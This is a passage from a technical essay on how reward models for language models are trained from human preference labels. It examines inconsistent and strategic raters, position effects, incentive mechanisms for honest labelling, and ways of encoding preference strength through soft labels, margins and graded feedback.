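To correct the sizes, a developer has to estimate the rater's precision at each stage of the shift and divide the log-odds by it before combining the labels. Random ordering makes this easier because the early and late pairs are then equally strong on average. Any general fall in log-odds then comes from either more noise or the rater caring less, and within a single afternoon, more noise is usually the more plausible explanation. The correction would express all of a rater's preferences in units of her first-hour noise but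 would not show how those units compare with another rater's.

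## Inconsistent answers with no settled preference behind them

Suppose a rater with no medical training compares two answers about taking two drugs together. One is correct and the other could put someone in hospital, but she can't tell which is which, so over many showings she picks each about half the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a utility difference of zero, as it would for two equally friendly greetings. The argument's fifth premise excludes such cases by assuming that a settled preference exists before the question is asked. When that premise fails, an even split doesn't mean that little is at stake.

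### Other causes of a flip

A rater is nearly indifferent when she has an opinion of both responses and values them almost equally. A rater's answers can flip for four reasons besides near-indifference, fatigue and deliberate mixing.

| Cause | What it means | Sign that separates it from near-indifference |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | She answers only because the form requires it | She also splits evenly between either response and a third that informed people reject |
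| Incomplete preference | She finds neither response better, but doesn't find them equally good | A small improvement to one response doesn't tip the choice |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Her choices follow wording or layout, and settle when these stay fixed |
| Changing reading of the question | "Helpful" means "informative" to her one day and "kind" the next | Her choices on many pairs change together, and settle when the question names one quality |

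The Fechnerian model implies a way to detect a missing opinion. If A and B have equal utility for a rater who chooses A over C nine times in ten, the rater must also choose B over C nine times in ten. A rater who is guessing splits evenly on all three pairs.

Incomplete preferences are harder to detect. Utility models assume that preferences are complete, meaning that a person finds at least one of any two options as good as the other. But a rater might be unable to rank a frank reply to a grieving person against a gentle one. Suppose someone fixes a clumsy sentence in the frank reply, and she always prefers the fixed version to the original. If she had valued the frank and gentle replies equally, the fix should make her choose the frank one more often. If she can't rank them, she will probably waver as before. But moderate utility models also predict a weak response here, because the replies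 are so different. A developer would have to try improvements of several sizes and see whether her choices shift gradually from the start or don't change until an improvement is large enough to decide them. This would require many answers, since distinguishing a choice rate of 55 per cent from 50 per cent alone takes about 400.

People may construct their preferences from memory. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021) describe theories in which people retrieve relevant experiences while deciding, and incomplete retrieval makes their choices unstable.

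Different readings of a question don't always cause flips. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which challenges the fifth premise directly, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. If both raters keep to their own reading, each will be consistent, and repeating the question won't reveal the difference.

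Sometimes both readings are legitimate. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when the present country formed. They asked Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt. On 79 per cent of 107 prompts, at least two of the three judges each accepted more than one response. But participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce a figure of about 80 per cent. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they do so because a prompt has different readings.

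### Answers from people with no opinion

Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, later research found that offering a "don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers, and that non-attitudes don't predict behaviour or fit with a person's related opinions.

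Low stability could also come from weak but real preferences. Suppose 65 per cent of people take the same side in two interviews. This could happen if each person leans towards one side and picks it 77 per cent of the time, or if 30 per cent have fixed opinions and the other 70 per cent choose at random.

| Number of interviews | Same side every time, if everyone has a weak lean | Same side every time, if 70% toss a coin |
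|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 36% | 39% |
| 10 | 8% | 30% |

Two or three interviews aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and four are barely enough. A developer who repeats each comparison once will therefore learn how often raters change their answers, but not whether they do so because their preferences are weak or because they have none.

### Coherent preferences that change

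Variable choices can also come from preferences that are orderly at every moment but change over time. In the mixture model, a person has several complete rankings and draws one for each choice. The probability of choosing A over B is the share of draws in which A ranks higher. In *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012) found that a restrictive model built on such rankings, with ties allowed, described people's choices well. They concluded that researchers should try to explain why preferences look orderly rather than develop new theories of intransitive preference.

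*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports a similar result. Participants faced ten choices in each of three categories (art, brands and gambles) and made each choice 15 times. The choices of most participants, including everyone with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, fitted a probabilistic model of transitive preference.

A fit of this kind is weaker evidence for settled preferences than it may seem. For up to five options, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* explains, the mixture model's main requirement is that for any three of them

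P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80 per cent of the time, fails the test, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. Someone who tosses a coin every time passes, with a total of 0.5. Passing therefore rules out strong cycles, but it can't show that the person has any preference.

When a rater's preferences change, how often she picks an answer no longer reliably shows how strongly she prefers it, as also happens when raters form opposed camps. Suppose she judges by accuracy 60 per cent of the time and by warmth the rest, and that A is better by 5 on accuracy and B is better by 5 on warmth. She picks A about 60 per cent of the time, which suggests a difference of 0.4, although her average difference is 1.

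The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's approach offers a way to detect such changes. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences can change between blocks of trials but not within one, so they treat reversals within a block as errors. A developer could repeat some comparisons within a session and others on a later day. If a rater agrees with herself 95 per cent of the time within a session but only 60 per cent across days, she has probably changed her view or her reading of the question. If she were nearly indifferent and the noise in her answers were constant, the two rates would be the same, unless she remembered her earlier answers.

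### Position and other cues

Constructed preferences can depend on something as trivial as position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In log-odds, that is a difference of nearly 1.39 between identical products.

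Developers usually randomise which response appears on which side, so a rater's bias towards one side shows up as inconsistent answers. Suppose A is better by 1 in log-odds, and appearing on the right adds 1.39 to a response's log-odds. The rater picks A 92 per cent of the time when it is on the right and 40 per cent when it is on the left. The overall rate is 66 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.66, so the preference looks a third weaker than it is. If the developer has recorded the positions, averaging the two log-odds, 2.39 and −0.39, recovers the true difference of 1.

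Without a record of positions, a model would count their effect as noise, like the taste for jokes in the previous section. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) shows the same problem in data on portfolio choices.

There is little direct evidence about how strongly position affects people comparing chatbot answers. In the study of response similarity from the first section, ratings stayed highly stable when annotators saw the pairs again in reverse order. But those annotators weren't choosing a winner, so position may have mattered less than it would in a choice. Developers could easily check for an effect without repeating any questions. If responses are placed at random and position has no effect, the left-hand response should win half the time, and 10,000 comparisons would be enough to measure its win rate to within about one percentage point.

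Wu also ran an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of these pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to report 91 per cent of the switches. Wu takes this as evidence that asking people for their preferences partly creates them. However, people may have forgotten the wording of two short texts that they no longer saw side by side. Some justifications matched the response the person had originally chosen. Missing a switch also doesn't show that someone would choose differently if asked again.

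### Ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (such as misreading the task) and genuine preferences. They propose checking whether a rater is consistent over time, across wordings, across orders of presentation, and between items that involve the same value. Instability over time suggests a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and sensitivity to order suggests careless answering. They tested consistency over time in PRISM and across wordings in PluriHarms.

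In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people chat with 21 language models and score the responses on a slider, recorded as 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the dataset where a person's scores for the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
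| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

These are the only true repeats in the analysis, and people may have scored some of them at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and a model can produce the same text twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply to someone's thanks for investment advice. It is unlikely to have come up word for word in two conversations, so the two copies probably appeared together. The three "Hello" scores must come from at least two screens. Four of the nine published examples include a score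 of exactly 50, which is consistent with people sometimes leaving the slider in the middle.

The categories also depend heavily on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine a basis for any preference, so they put all 18 cases with generic content in that category. They selected cases because the scores differed, so the 57 per cent they classed as non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent cases, not of all ratings.

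Their broader finding was that the typical PRISM rater scored more than half of similar pairs at least 15 points apart. The simpler explanation is probably that these pairs included different responses to the same prompt, which PRISM asked people to score side by side, and people should score good and bad answers differently. A robustness check lists about 44,000 similar pairs, or some 30 per rater, nearly all with virtually identical prompts, which is roughly what one would expect if such responses were counted.

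In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful it would be to answer 150 prompts, and no one rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts from the set and counted 240 of 673 pairs of ratings as inconsistent. But they had expected ratings to differ on four of the seven prompt pairs, and 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings clearly differed in the expected direction. Such differences aren't surprising, since a language model had written 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same request.

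The better evidence comes from three pairs of requests in Ghafouri and colleagues' study, which a single researcher judged equivalent. Even so, 17 per cent of raters gave paired requests scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. This suggests that wording affects scores, although some raters may have thought maximising power sounded less malicious.

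### The 18.6 per cent figure

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. This result uses another measure, the inconsistency ratio, which also involves no repeats:

(variance of a rater's scores within a theme) / (variance expected for the same number of her scores drawn at random).

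A low ratio means that a rater scores prompts on the same theme alike, which is different from giving the same prompt the same score twice. Suppose one rater gives every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20. Her ratio is zero, the best possible. Another gives the five prompts on each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous each request is. Her ratio is slightly above 1, which counts as no better than random grouping, even if she would repeat every score exactly. In a dataset built from graded versions of the same requests, raters therefore get worse ratios when their scores reflect the grades.

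The headline numbers also need correcting. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The headline reversal rate of 18.7 per cent, or 28 of 150 verdicts, seems to add the results of two opposite filters. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts (11.3 per cent), and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. Some reversals would occur even with random halves, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

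The less consistent half also gave lower harm ratings. Removing them could therefore replace lenient judgements with strict ones, without removing much noise.

### Dropping or keeping inconsistent labels

The random utility reading treats inconsistent labels as evidence that two responses are close in value. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They say a rater who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object to extending this treatment to answers with no preference behind them (non-attitudes) or answers that follow features a model shouldn't learn, such as wording or order. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this improves reward models.

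Leaving non-attitudes in the data makes preferences look weaker, as lapses of attention do. Wu trained reward models after reversing a random share of the labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16 per cent of labels were reversed for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. Annotators who guess are wrong half the time, so these rates correspond to guessing on about a third and two-thirds of labels. Accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem, since it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed.

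Dropping inconsistent labels distorts preference strength in the other direction. Suppose a developer asks each question twice and keeps only matching answers. If the rater picks A with probability p, the odds of two As against two Bs are (p / (1 − p))², so every log-odds doubles. This preserves the ratios between preferences in the filtered data, but makes them look twice as strong as equally strong preferences that raters judged only once. If the developer asks ten times and keeps only pairs with ten matching answers, the choice frequencies within those pairs contain no information about strength. The two-answer filter also keeps about half of the pairs on which the rater guesses at random.

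Dropping whole raters requires a reliable consistency score for each one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater agrees with herself on 15 of 20 repeats, the 95 per cent interval for her self-agreement rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, which includes both near-guessing and high consistency. Her score may also be lower than her colleagues' only because she received closer pairs. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that measures of consistency in economic choices distinguish poorly between individuals because people differ so little.

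Pooling the repeats by type of prompt would give more precise estimates, and the developer could then match the remedy to the cause. If raters flip between two greetings, their labels can stay in the data as near-ties. If their choices depend on where an answer appears, the developer can estimate that effect and remove it. If they keep changing how they read "helpful", asking separate questions about accuracy and kindness would help more than collecting more labels. For the two answers about combining drugs, raters could use a "can't judge" button, and the developer could send the comparison to a pharmacist.

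## Raters who label strategically

The argument's sixth premise is that a rater always marks the response that seems better to her at that moment. But raters have a reason not to do this if a developer reads consistency as preference strength. A rater who slightly prefers A, and would honestly choose it 60 per cent of the time, can make her preference count for more by choosing A every time.

Statisticians often add half an observation to each side so that a unanimous result doesn't give infinite log-odds. With this adjustment, if the strategic rater chooses A in all ten repeats, her estimated log-odds are ln(10.5 / 0.5) = 3.04. Her true log-odds are 0.41, so her preference appears more than seven times as strong as it is. An honest rater with the same preference would choose A all ten times with a probability of only 0.6 per cent. But the developer can't identify the strategic rater from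 her unanimous answers, because an honest rater with a strong preference would give the same ones.

### Three motives

Raters might misreport to influence the trained model, to earn pay that depends on agreeing with other raters, or to pass a check on their own consistency. In the invented population below, 70 per cent of raters slightly prefer A and choose it 60 per cent of the time when honest. The other 30 per cent slightly prefer B and, when honest, choose it 60 per cent of the time.

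| What raters do | Share for A | A rater contradicts herself | Two raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 54% | 48% | 50% |
| Seek influence: always pick their favourite | 70% | 0% | 42% |
| Seek agreement: pick the likely majority answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Seek consistency: repeat their first honest answer | 54% | 0% | 50% |

All three strategies remove inconsistency, so every rater's preference looks as strong as the method allows. Their effects on disagreement differ. When raters exaggerate, the vote share shows only how many lean each way. This lowers disagreement here, but would raise it from 42 to 50 per cent if 51 per cent of raters leaned slightly towards A and the rest already chose B every time. Paying raters for agreement makes a weak majority look unanimous.

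When raters repeat their first answer, the vote share doesn't change, but noise looks like lasting disagreement, as it does when raters remember their first answer. The gap between the last two columns is 2 percentage points for the honest raters and 50 for those who repeat themselves.

### When honesty is the best strategy

Economists call a question incentive compatible if no respondent can gain by answering untruthfully. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, applied this idea to surveys that ask the public to value things markets don't sell, such as a new park. A question is consequential if the respondent cares about the outcome and thinks her answer might affect it. Otherwise every answer serves her equally well, so economic theory can't predict which one she will give.

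The safest consequential question is a single vote between two options, such as whether to build a park at a stated tax, provided that each extra yes makes the park more likely and everyone must pay if it is built. A respondent can then only hurt herself by voting against her preference. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau give conditions under which a series of such votes is also incentive compatible. Their field experiment suggests that people can answer truthfully if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

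If the developer uses ten repeats of one comparison to measure how strong a rater's preference is, the repeats no longer work as ten separate votes. Together they give a single number, and the rater gains by making it as large as she can.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove this for ordinary pooled training. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the training comparisons match the choices the finished model will face, and that each rater supplies the same share of labels on every comparison. The finished model then behaves like a rater drawn at random. If one of k raters prefers A by d and raises her choice probability from σ(d) to 1, the model picks A more often by (1 − σ(d))/k, and she gains

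d × (1 − σ(d)) / k.

This is positive whenever she has a preference, so she always gains by exaggerating. They also prove that honesty is optimal if raters always pick their favourites, because raters can then misreport only the direction of a preference, and training amounts to counting votes on each comparison.

However, counting votes discards intensity, and the loss has no upper limit when a few people care a lot and a large majority barely cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four real datasets, including one of 2,387 people's choices between chatbot responses. This is only moderately reassuring, because they estimated how much people cared by fitting Bradley–Terry to the same kind of choices.

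With three or more responses to a prompt, a rater may even gain by reversing a preference. Pooled training then follows the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this as a reason for annotators to misreport. A rater who likes A best, B nearly as much and C least can help A by voting for C over B, which lowers the win rate of A's main rival. If she did so every time, a developer would infer that she strongly prefers C to B.

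### Charging raters for their influence

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose penalising exaggeration. In their scheme, raters state a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. They illustrate the problem with a rater who gives A 60 per cent when everyone else gives it 20. One way to combine these opinions takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to total 100 per cent, which puts A at 33. If she claims 87 per cent instead, A ends up at 60, which matches her true view. In log-odds, she has overstated a preference of 0.41 as 1.87.

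Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the harm their reports do to others. The developer picks the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each rater pays the amount by which her participation increases the other raters' total distance. She wants to minimise this charge plus the distance between the combined opinion and her own. Apart from a constant she can't affect, that sum equals the whole group's total distance, which the developer minimises if she reports honestly, so no other report can serve her better.

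For example, suppose three raters give A 20, 20 and 60 per cent, and distance is the squared difference between a rater's true opinion and the combined opinion. The combined opinion is the average, 33 per cent. If the third rater claims 100 per cent instead of 60, the average rises to 47 per cent, which reduces her distance by 0.053 but raises her charge by 0.107.

The proof assumes that a rater cares only about this distance and money, that their effects add together, and that the developer knows the right distance measure and can enforce the charges. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most feedback collection today imposes no such charges, and suggest taxes or negative payments. They did not test the charges on people. The scheme also treats a given distance as equally bad for everyone, so it would produce honest probabilities without showing who has the most at stake.

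### The price of resisting manipulation

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for a solution without payments. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Existing methods are not strategyproof, as a simple example with two features, here called accuracy and warmth, shows. A balanced answer scores ½ on each, and a blunt answer scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. One rater values only accuracy and another only warmth.

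A method that estimates each rater's utilities and maximises the total picks the balanced answer, which has a total utility of 1, compared with ¾ for the blunt answer. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, the method picks the blunt answer, and her utility rises from ½ to ¾. She could also get this result by exaggerating her preferences. She honestly picks the blunt answer over the balanced one 56 per cent of the time, and the method would switch to the blunt answer if she more than doubled all her log-odds, which would raise that figure above 62 per cent.

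In the paper's most extreme example, one strategic rater out of k makes the trained model almost worthless to everyone. This example is rather special because the other raters' combined preferences are only as strong as the strongest preference a single rater can report.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible total utility. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer worth 1, share a second choice worth 0.99, and value everything else at about 0. Picking the shared second choice gives a total utility of 9.9, while following any one rater gives about 1. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two fixed options. If the rule is randomised, it must be a lottery over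 such rules. The theorem covers methods without payments and allows raters to have any preferences. Vote counting in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model doesn't have to follow one rater because there are only ever two answers to choose between, but it can still lose a lot of utility.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do better by restricting the problem and using medians. The developer estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the median for each feature, making a cautious allowance for estimation error. If five raters' weights on warmth are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last rater claims 6 instead of 0.6, the average jumps from 0.4 to 1.48 but the median stays at 0.4. A rater's possible gain from misreporting then shrinks towards zero as she labels more comparisons. This result requires utilities that are weighted sums of the features, Bradley–Terry choices, a model that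 can change each feature independently of the others, and enough labels from each rater to cover every model that training might produce.

They also claim that the method approaches the best possible model as the numbers of raters and labels grow. The proof treats the median as converging on the average, which seems to require symmetrically distributed opinions. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of raters strongly disliked a joke about a worrying symptom, the median stays at +1 however many raters there are, while the average is −2.3. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far extreme raters are from the middle, so it also fails to reflect strong preferences that are sincere.

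### Payment for agreement and consistency checks

Many paid raters will never use the model they help to train, so their pay may matter more to them than their influence on the model. A simple bonus for matching another rater gives raters in the minority a reason to hide their preferences. If a rater prefers B but expects 70 per cent of the others to choose A, she more than doubles her chance of the bonus by choosing A.

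Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes meant to reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer. In *Carrot and Stick* (2024), a rater gets a bonus for agreeing with one peer and a penalty for agreeing with another. Suppose she compares A with B, one peer compares A with C, and a second compares B with C. If she picks A, she gains when the first peer picks A and loses when the second picks B. Honesty pays under a version of strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if she prefers A to B, that is a sign that A also does better than B against other answers.

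The scheme fails for a rater who knows her taste is unusual. If she prefers A but expects other raters to choose A over C 40 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, she will earn more by picking B.

These schemes can also reward a whole group for ignoring the question. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that honesty is always an equilibrium of standard peer prediction, so nobody gains by being the only one to lie, but that there are other equilibria too. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes paying raters according to how closely their rankings agree, and its strongest guarantee holds only if raters can't coordinate on some outside ordering of the items. An obvious ordering for chatbot answers would be length, and if everyone ranked the longer answer higher, their rankings would agree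 perfectly but reveal nothing about quality.

Consistency checks can reward raters for following a simple rule instead of judging the answers. Suppose a developer repeats 20 comparisons and drops any rater who agrees with herself on fewer than 15. An honest rater with a 75 per cent chance of picking the better answer each time will agree with herself on 62.5 per cent of the repeats on average, and has only an 18 per cent chance of passing. A rater who always picks the longer answer will certainly pass. The check would therefore remove most honest raters with weak preferences and keep those who follow a rule. A developer who wants to learn from repeats should probably pay raters the same however consistent they are, and avoid announcing which comparisons will be repeated.

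### Evidence that people do this

There seems to be no direct study of whether people who label data for reward models exaggerate their preferences or change their answers to suit a payment scheme. The nearest evidence on payment is a controlled online experiment that Xi Alice Gao and colleagues published in 2014. Participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers when peer prediction tied their pay to each other's answers, whereas most were honest when their pay didn't depend on agreement. They played the same game together repeatedly, which made coordination easier than it would be for raters who never meet.

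There is better evidence that people act differently when an algorithm is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people use a custom music player. Those told that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes used these buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those told it learned from listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end gave an average of 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

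People can press a button more often without overstating their preferences. Listening time is a closer test of exaggeration, because a person can exaggerate by staying longer with favourites and leaving other songs sooner. Listening times varied more among people who thought the algorithm used listening time, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These participants were also shaping their own recommendations, which gives them a stronger motive to exaggerate than a paid rater has.

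People sometimes change their choices to teach an AI, even when they won't benefit themselves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. People who were told that their answers would train an AI proposer changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they would benefit. They continued to do so in a later session, although the researchers had told them that their answers would no longer train anything.

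The participants may not have been acting strategically. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers designed a version of the experiment in which accepting unfair offers would have earned participants more both immediately and later. People training the AI rejected them anyway, which suggests they were acting more on intuition than calculation. Kool also told WashU, the researchers' university, that participants in the earlier experiments may not have been thinking about future consequences. The labels would mislead a developer either way, but payments designed for calculating raters might not correct them.

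### One rater among thousands

In general-purpose labelling by a large crowd, one label among hundreds of thousands probably has too little influence to be worth falsifying. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, a rater who always picks A on a comparison gains at most 0.28/k, in units of her own noise, which is negligible with 10,000 raters. This argument doesn't apply to pay or consistency checks, because a rater's income depends on her own answers however large the crowd is.

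It also fails for small expert panels. Suppose five doctors each compare the same two answers ten times, and the developer adds up their estimated log-odds. Four prefer B and pick it 60 per cent of the time, while the fifth prefers A and would honestly pick it 60 per cent of the time. If all five label honestly, the total favours B by about 1.22. If the fifth picks A every time, the total favours A by about 1.42.

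Coordinated groups can have a similar effect on a narrow subject, even in a large dataset. Suppose only 200 of 200,000 labels concern some political dispute, and honest raters would split evenly between A and B. If 20 of those labels come from a group that always picks A, A's share rises to 55 per cent and its score advantage to 0.20. That advantage multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7 in the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of 0.1. The group's votes change the split across the whole dataset by only 0.005 percentage points, so a developer would have to look at that one subject to notice them.

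## Reward models trained on signals of preference strength

Most datasets for reward models hold one label per pair, so raters can't contradict themselves on the same pair. A trained reward model still scores some responses close together and others far apart. These gaps can't come from raters changing their answers on individual pairs, so a developer who interprets them as preference strength needs to know what causes them.

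### Learning from one label per pair

Take a pair with a single label in favour of A, and let d be A's score minus B's. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as d grows, so training on this pair alone would widen the gap forever. Azar and colleagues described the consequences in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). If one response always wins in the data, its advantage is infinite, so no finite penalty for drifting from the starting model can restrain the language model. The paper proposes a squared loss with a finite target for the gap.

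Regularisation, which discourages extreme values, also keeps the gap finite. If training adds a penalty of 0.05d² to the loss, where d is the gap, an isolated pair settles at a gap of 1.63. With a tenth of that penalty, it settles at 3.36. For a given penalty, the gap is the same whether the winning answer is slightly better or much better.

In practice, the network treats similar pairs alike, so the label on one pair affects the gaps of others. Suppose 100 pairs each compare an answer that includes a worked example with one that doesn't, and the answer with the example wins 75 times. A network that distinguishes the answers only by whether they include an example gives every pair a gap of 1.10. If it can also distinguish mathematical questions from the rest, and the example wins 45 times out of 50 there and 30 out of 50 elsewhere, the gaps become 2.20 and 0.41. If it can distinguish every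 pair from the others, it can fit all 100 labels perfectly, and the gaps grow without limit. The inferred strength therefore depends on which pairs the network treats alike.

A reward model can learn about preference strength even from labels without noise. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 50 labelled pairs of simulated items whose true utilities they knew. They measured success with the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the utility difference across random pairs of items. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for none, and it ignores both the unit of measurement and which item is better. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training scored 0.53 on average both when the simulated choices were random and when the better item won every time, so choices of the worse item made no visible contribution.

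The network can learn strength from trade-offs instead. If a gain of one point in accuracy beats a gain of two points in warmth but loses to a gain of four, a point of accuracy is worth between two and four points of warmth. With enough such comparisons, the network can use the attributes of any two items to work out how far apart they are in utility. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun, Shen and Ton call this setting Bradley–Terry regression, because utility is a function of attributes rather than a separate number for each item. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a gain in one with a gain in the other.

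### What four raters can show

Some datasets have several raters per pair. The table shows how often four independent raters would produce each vote split, for different true shares of raters who prefer A.

| True share for A | Unanimous | 3 to 1 | 2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 25% | 49% | 26% |
| 90% | 66% | 30% | 5% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |

With four votes, a pair with a true split of 70/30 gets a unanimous result a quarter of the time. Four votes also distinguish poorly between strong and very strong preferences, since most pairs with a true share of 90 per cent get a unanimous vote, as do most pairs with a share of 99 per cent.

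### Soft labels, margins and ordinal feedback

The simplest way to use the vote is to replace the winner with a soft label, the share s of raters who chose A:

loss = −s ln σ(d) − (1 − s) ln σ(−d).

As in the first section, σ is the logistic curve and the best gap is the log-odds of s, so a 3–1 vote gives a target gap of 1.10. Training on all four labels separately gives the same target. The target for a unanimous vote is infinite unless the developer adds half a vote to each side, which makes the share 0.9 and the gap 2.20. That gap is too large for 70/30 pairs whose four labels happen to agree, because their correct gap is 0.85.

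A margin leaves the label as a plain win but makes the winner need a larger lead to reach the same loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin m might be 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even one. Meta used a loss of this form for Llama 2 in 2023, with larger margins where raters had marked a preference as stronger. The margin doesn't determine the gap d between the two rewards, because the loss still falls as the gap grows. With the penalty of 0.05d², a margin of 1 raises the gap of an isolated pair from 1.63 to 2.24. The gap therefore depends on the sizes of the margin and the penalty, both of which the developer has to choose.

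Graded labels are a third option. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the team behind Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, treated the top two alike and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues propose keeping all the grades and using them in the soft-label loss as numbers, such as 0.5 for "same" and 0.75 for "slightly better". They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population would think the response better. They assume only that the labels are right on average, meaning that the mean label for a pair equals the true share of the population that prefers A.

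Under that assumption, graded and binary labels have the same average loss for every possible reward model. With unlimited data, a reward model would therefore learn the same scores from either, and the advantage of grades is lower noise. Suppose the true share is 0.8. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8, so its variance is 0.16. With five grades, the least noisy unbiased labels are 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, so their variance is 0.01. A developer would need 16 binary labels to match the precision of one such graded label.

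The saving applies to estimating a vote share, which does not measure how much anyone cares about the difference. A rater who compares two answers that differ by one misspelt word would naturally mark the correct one "slightly better", but under the guideline she should mark it "better", since nearly everyone would prefer it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer grades gave more accurate reward models, both on data like the training data and on different data. These results support the theory, but they don't show that people can follow the guideline, because one of the four labelling systems used the true probabilities, which nobody knows for human raters.

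### Predicting the spread of opinion

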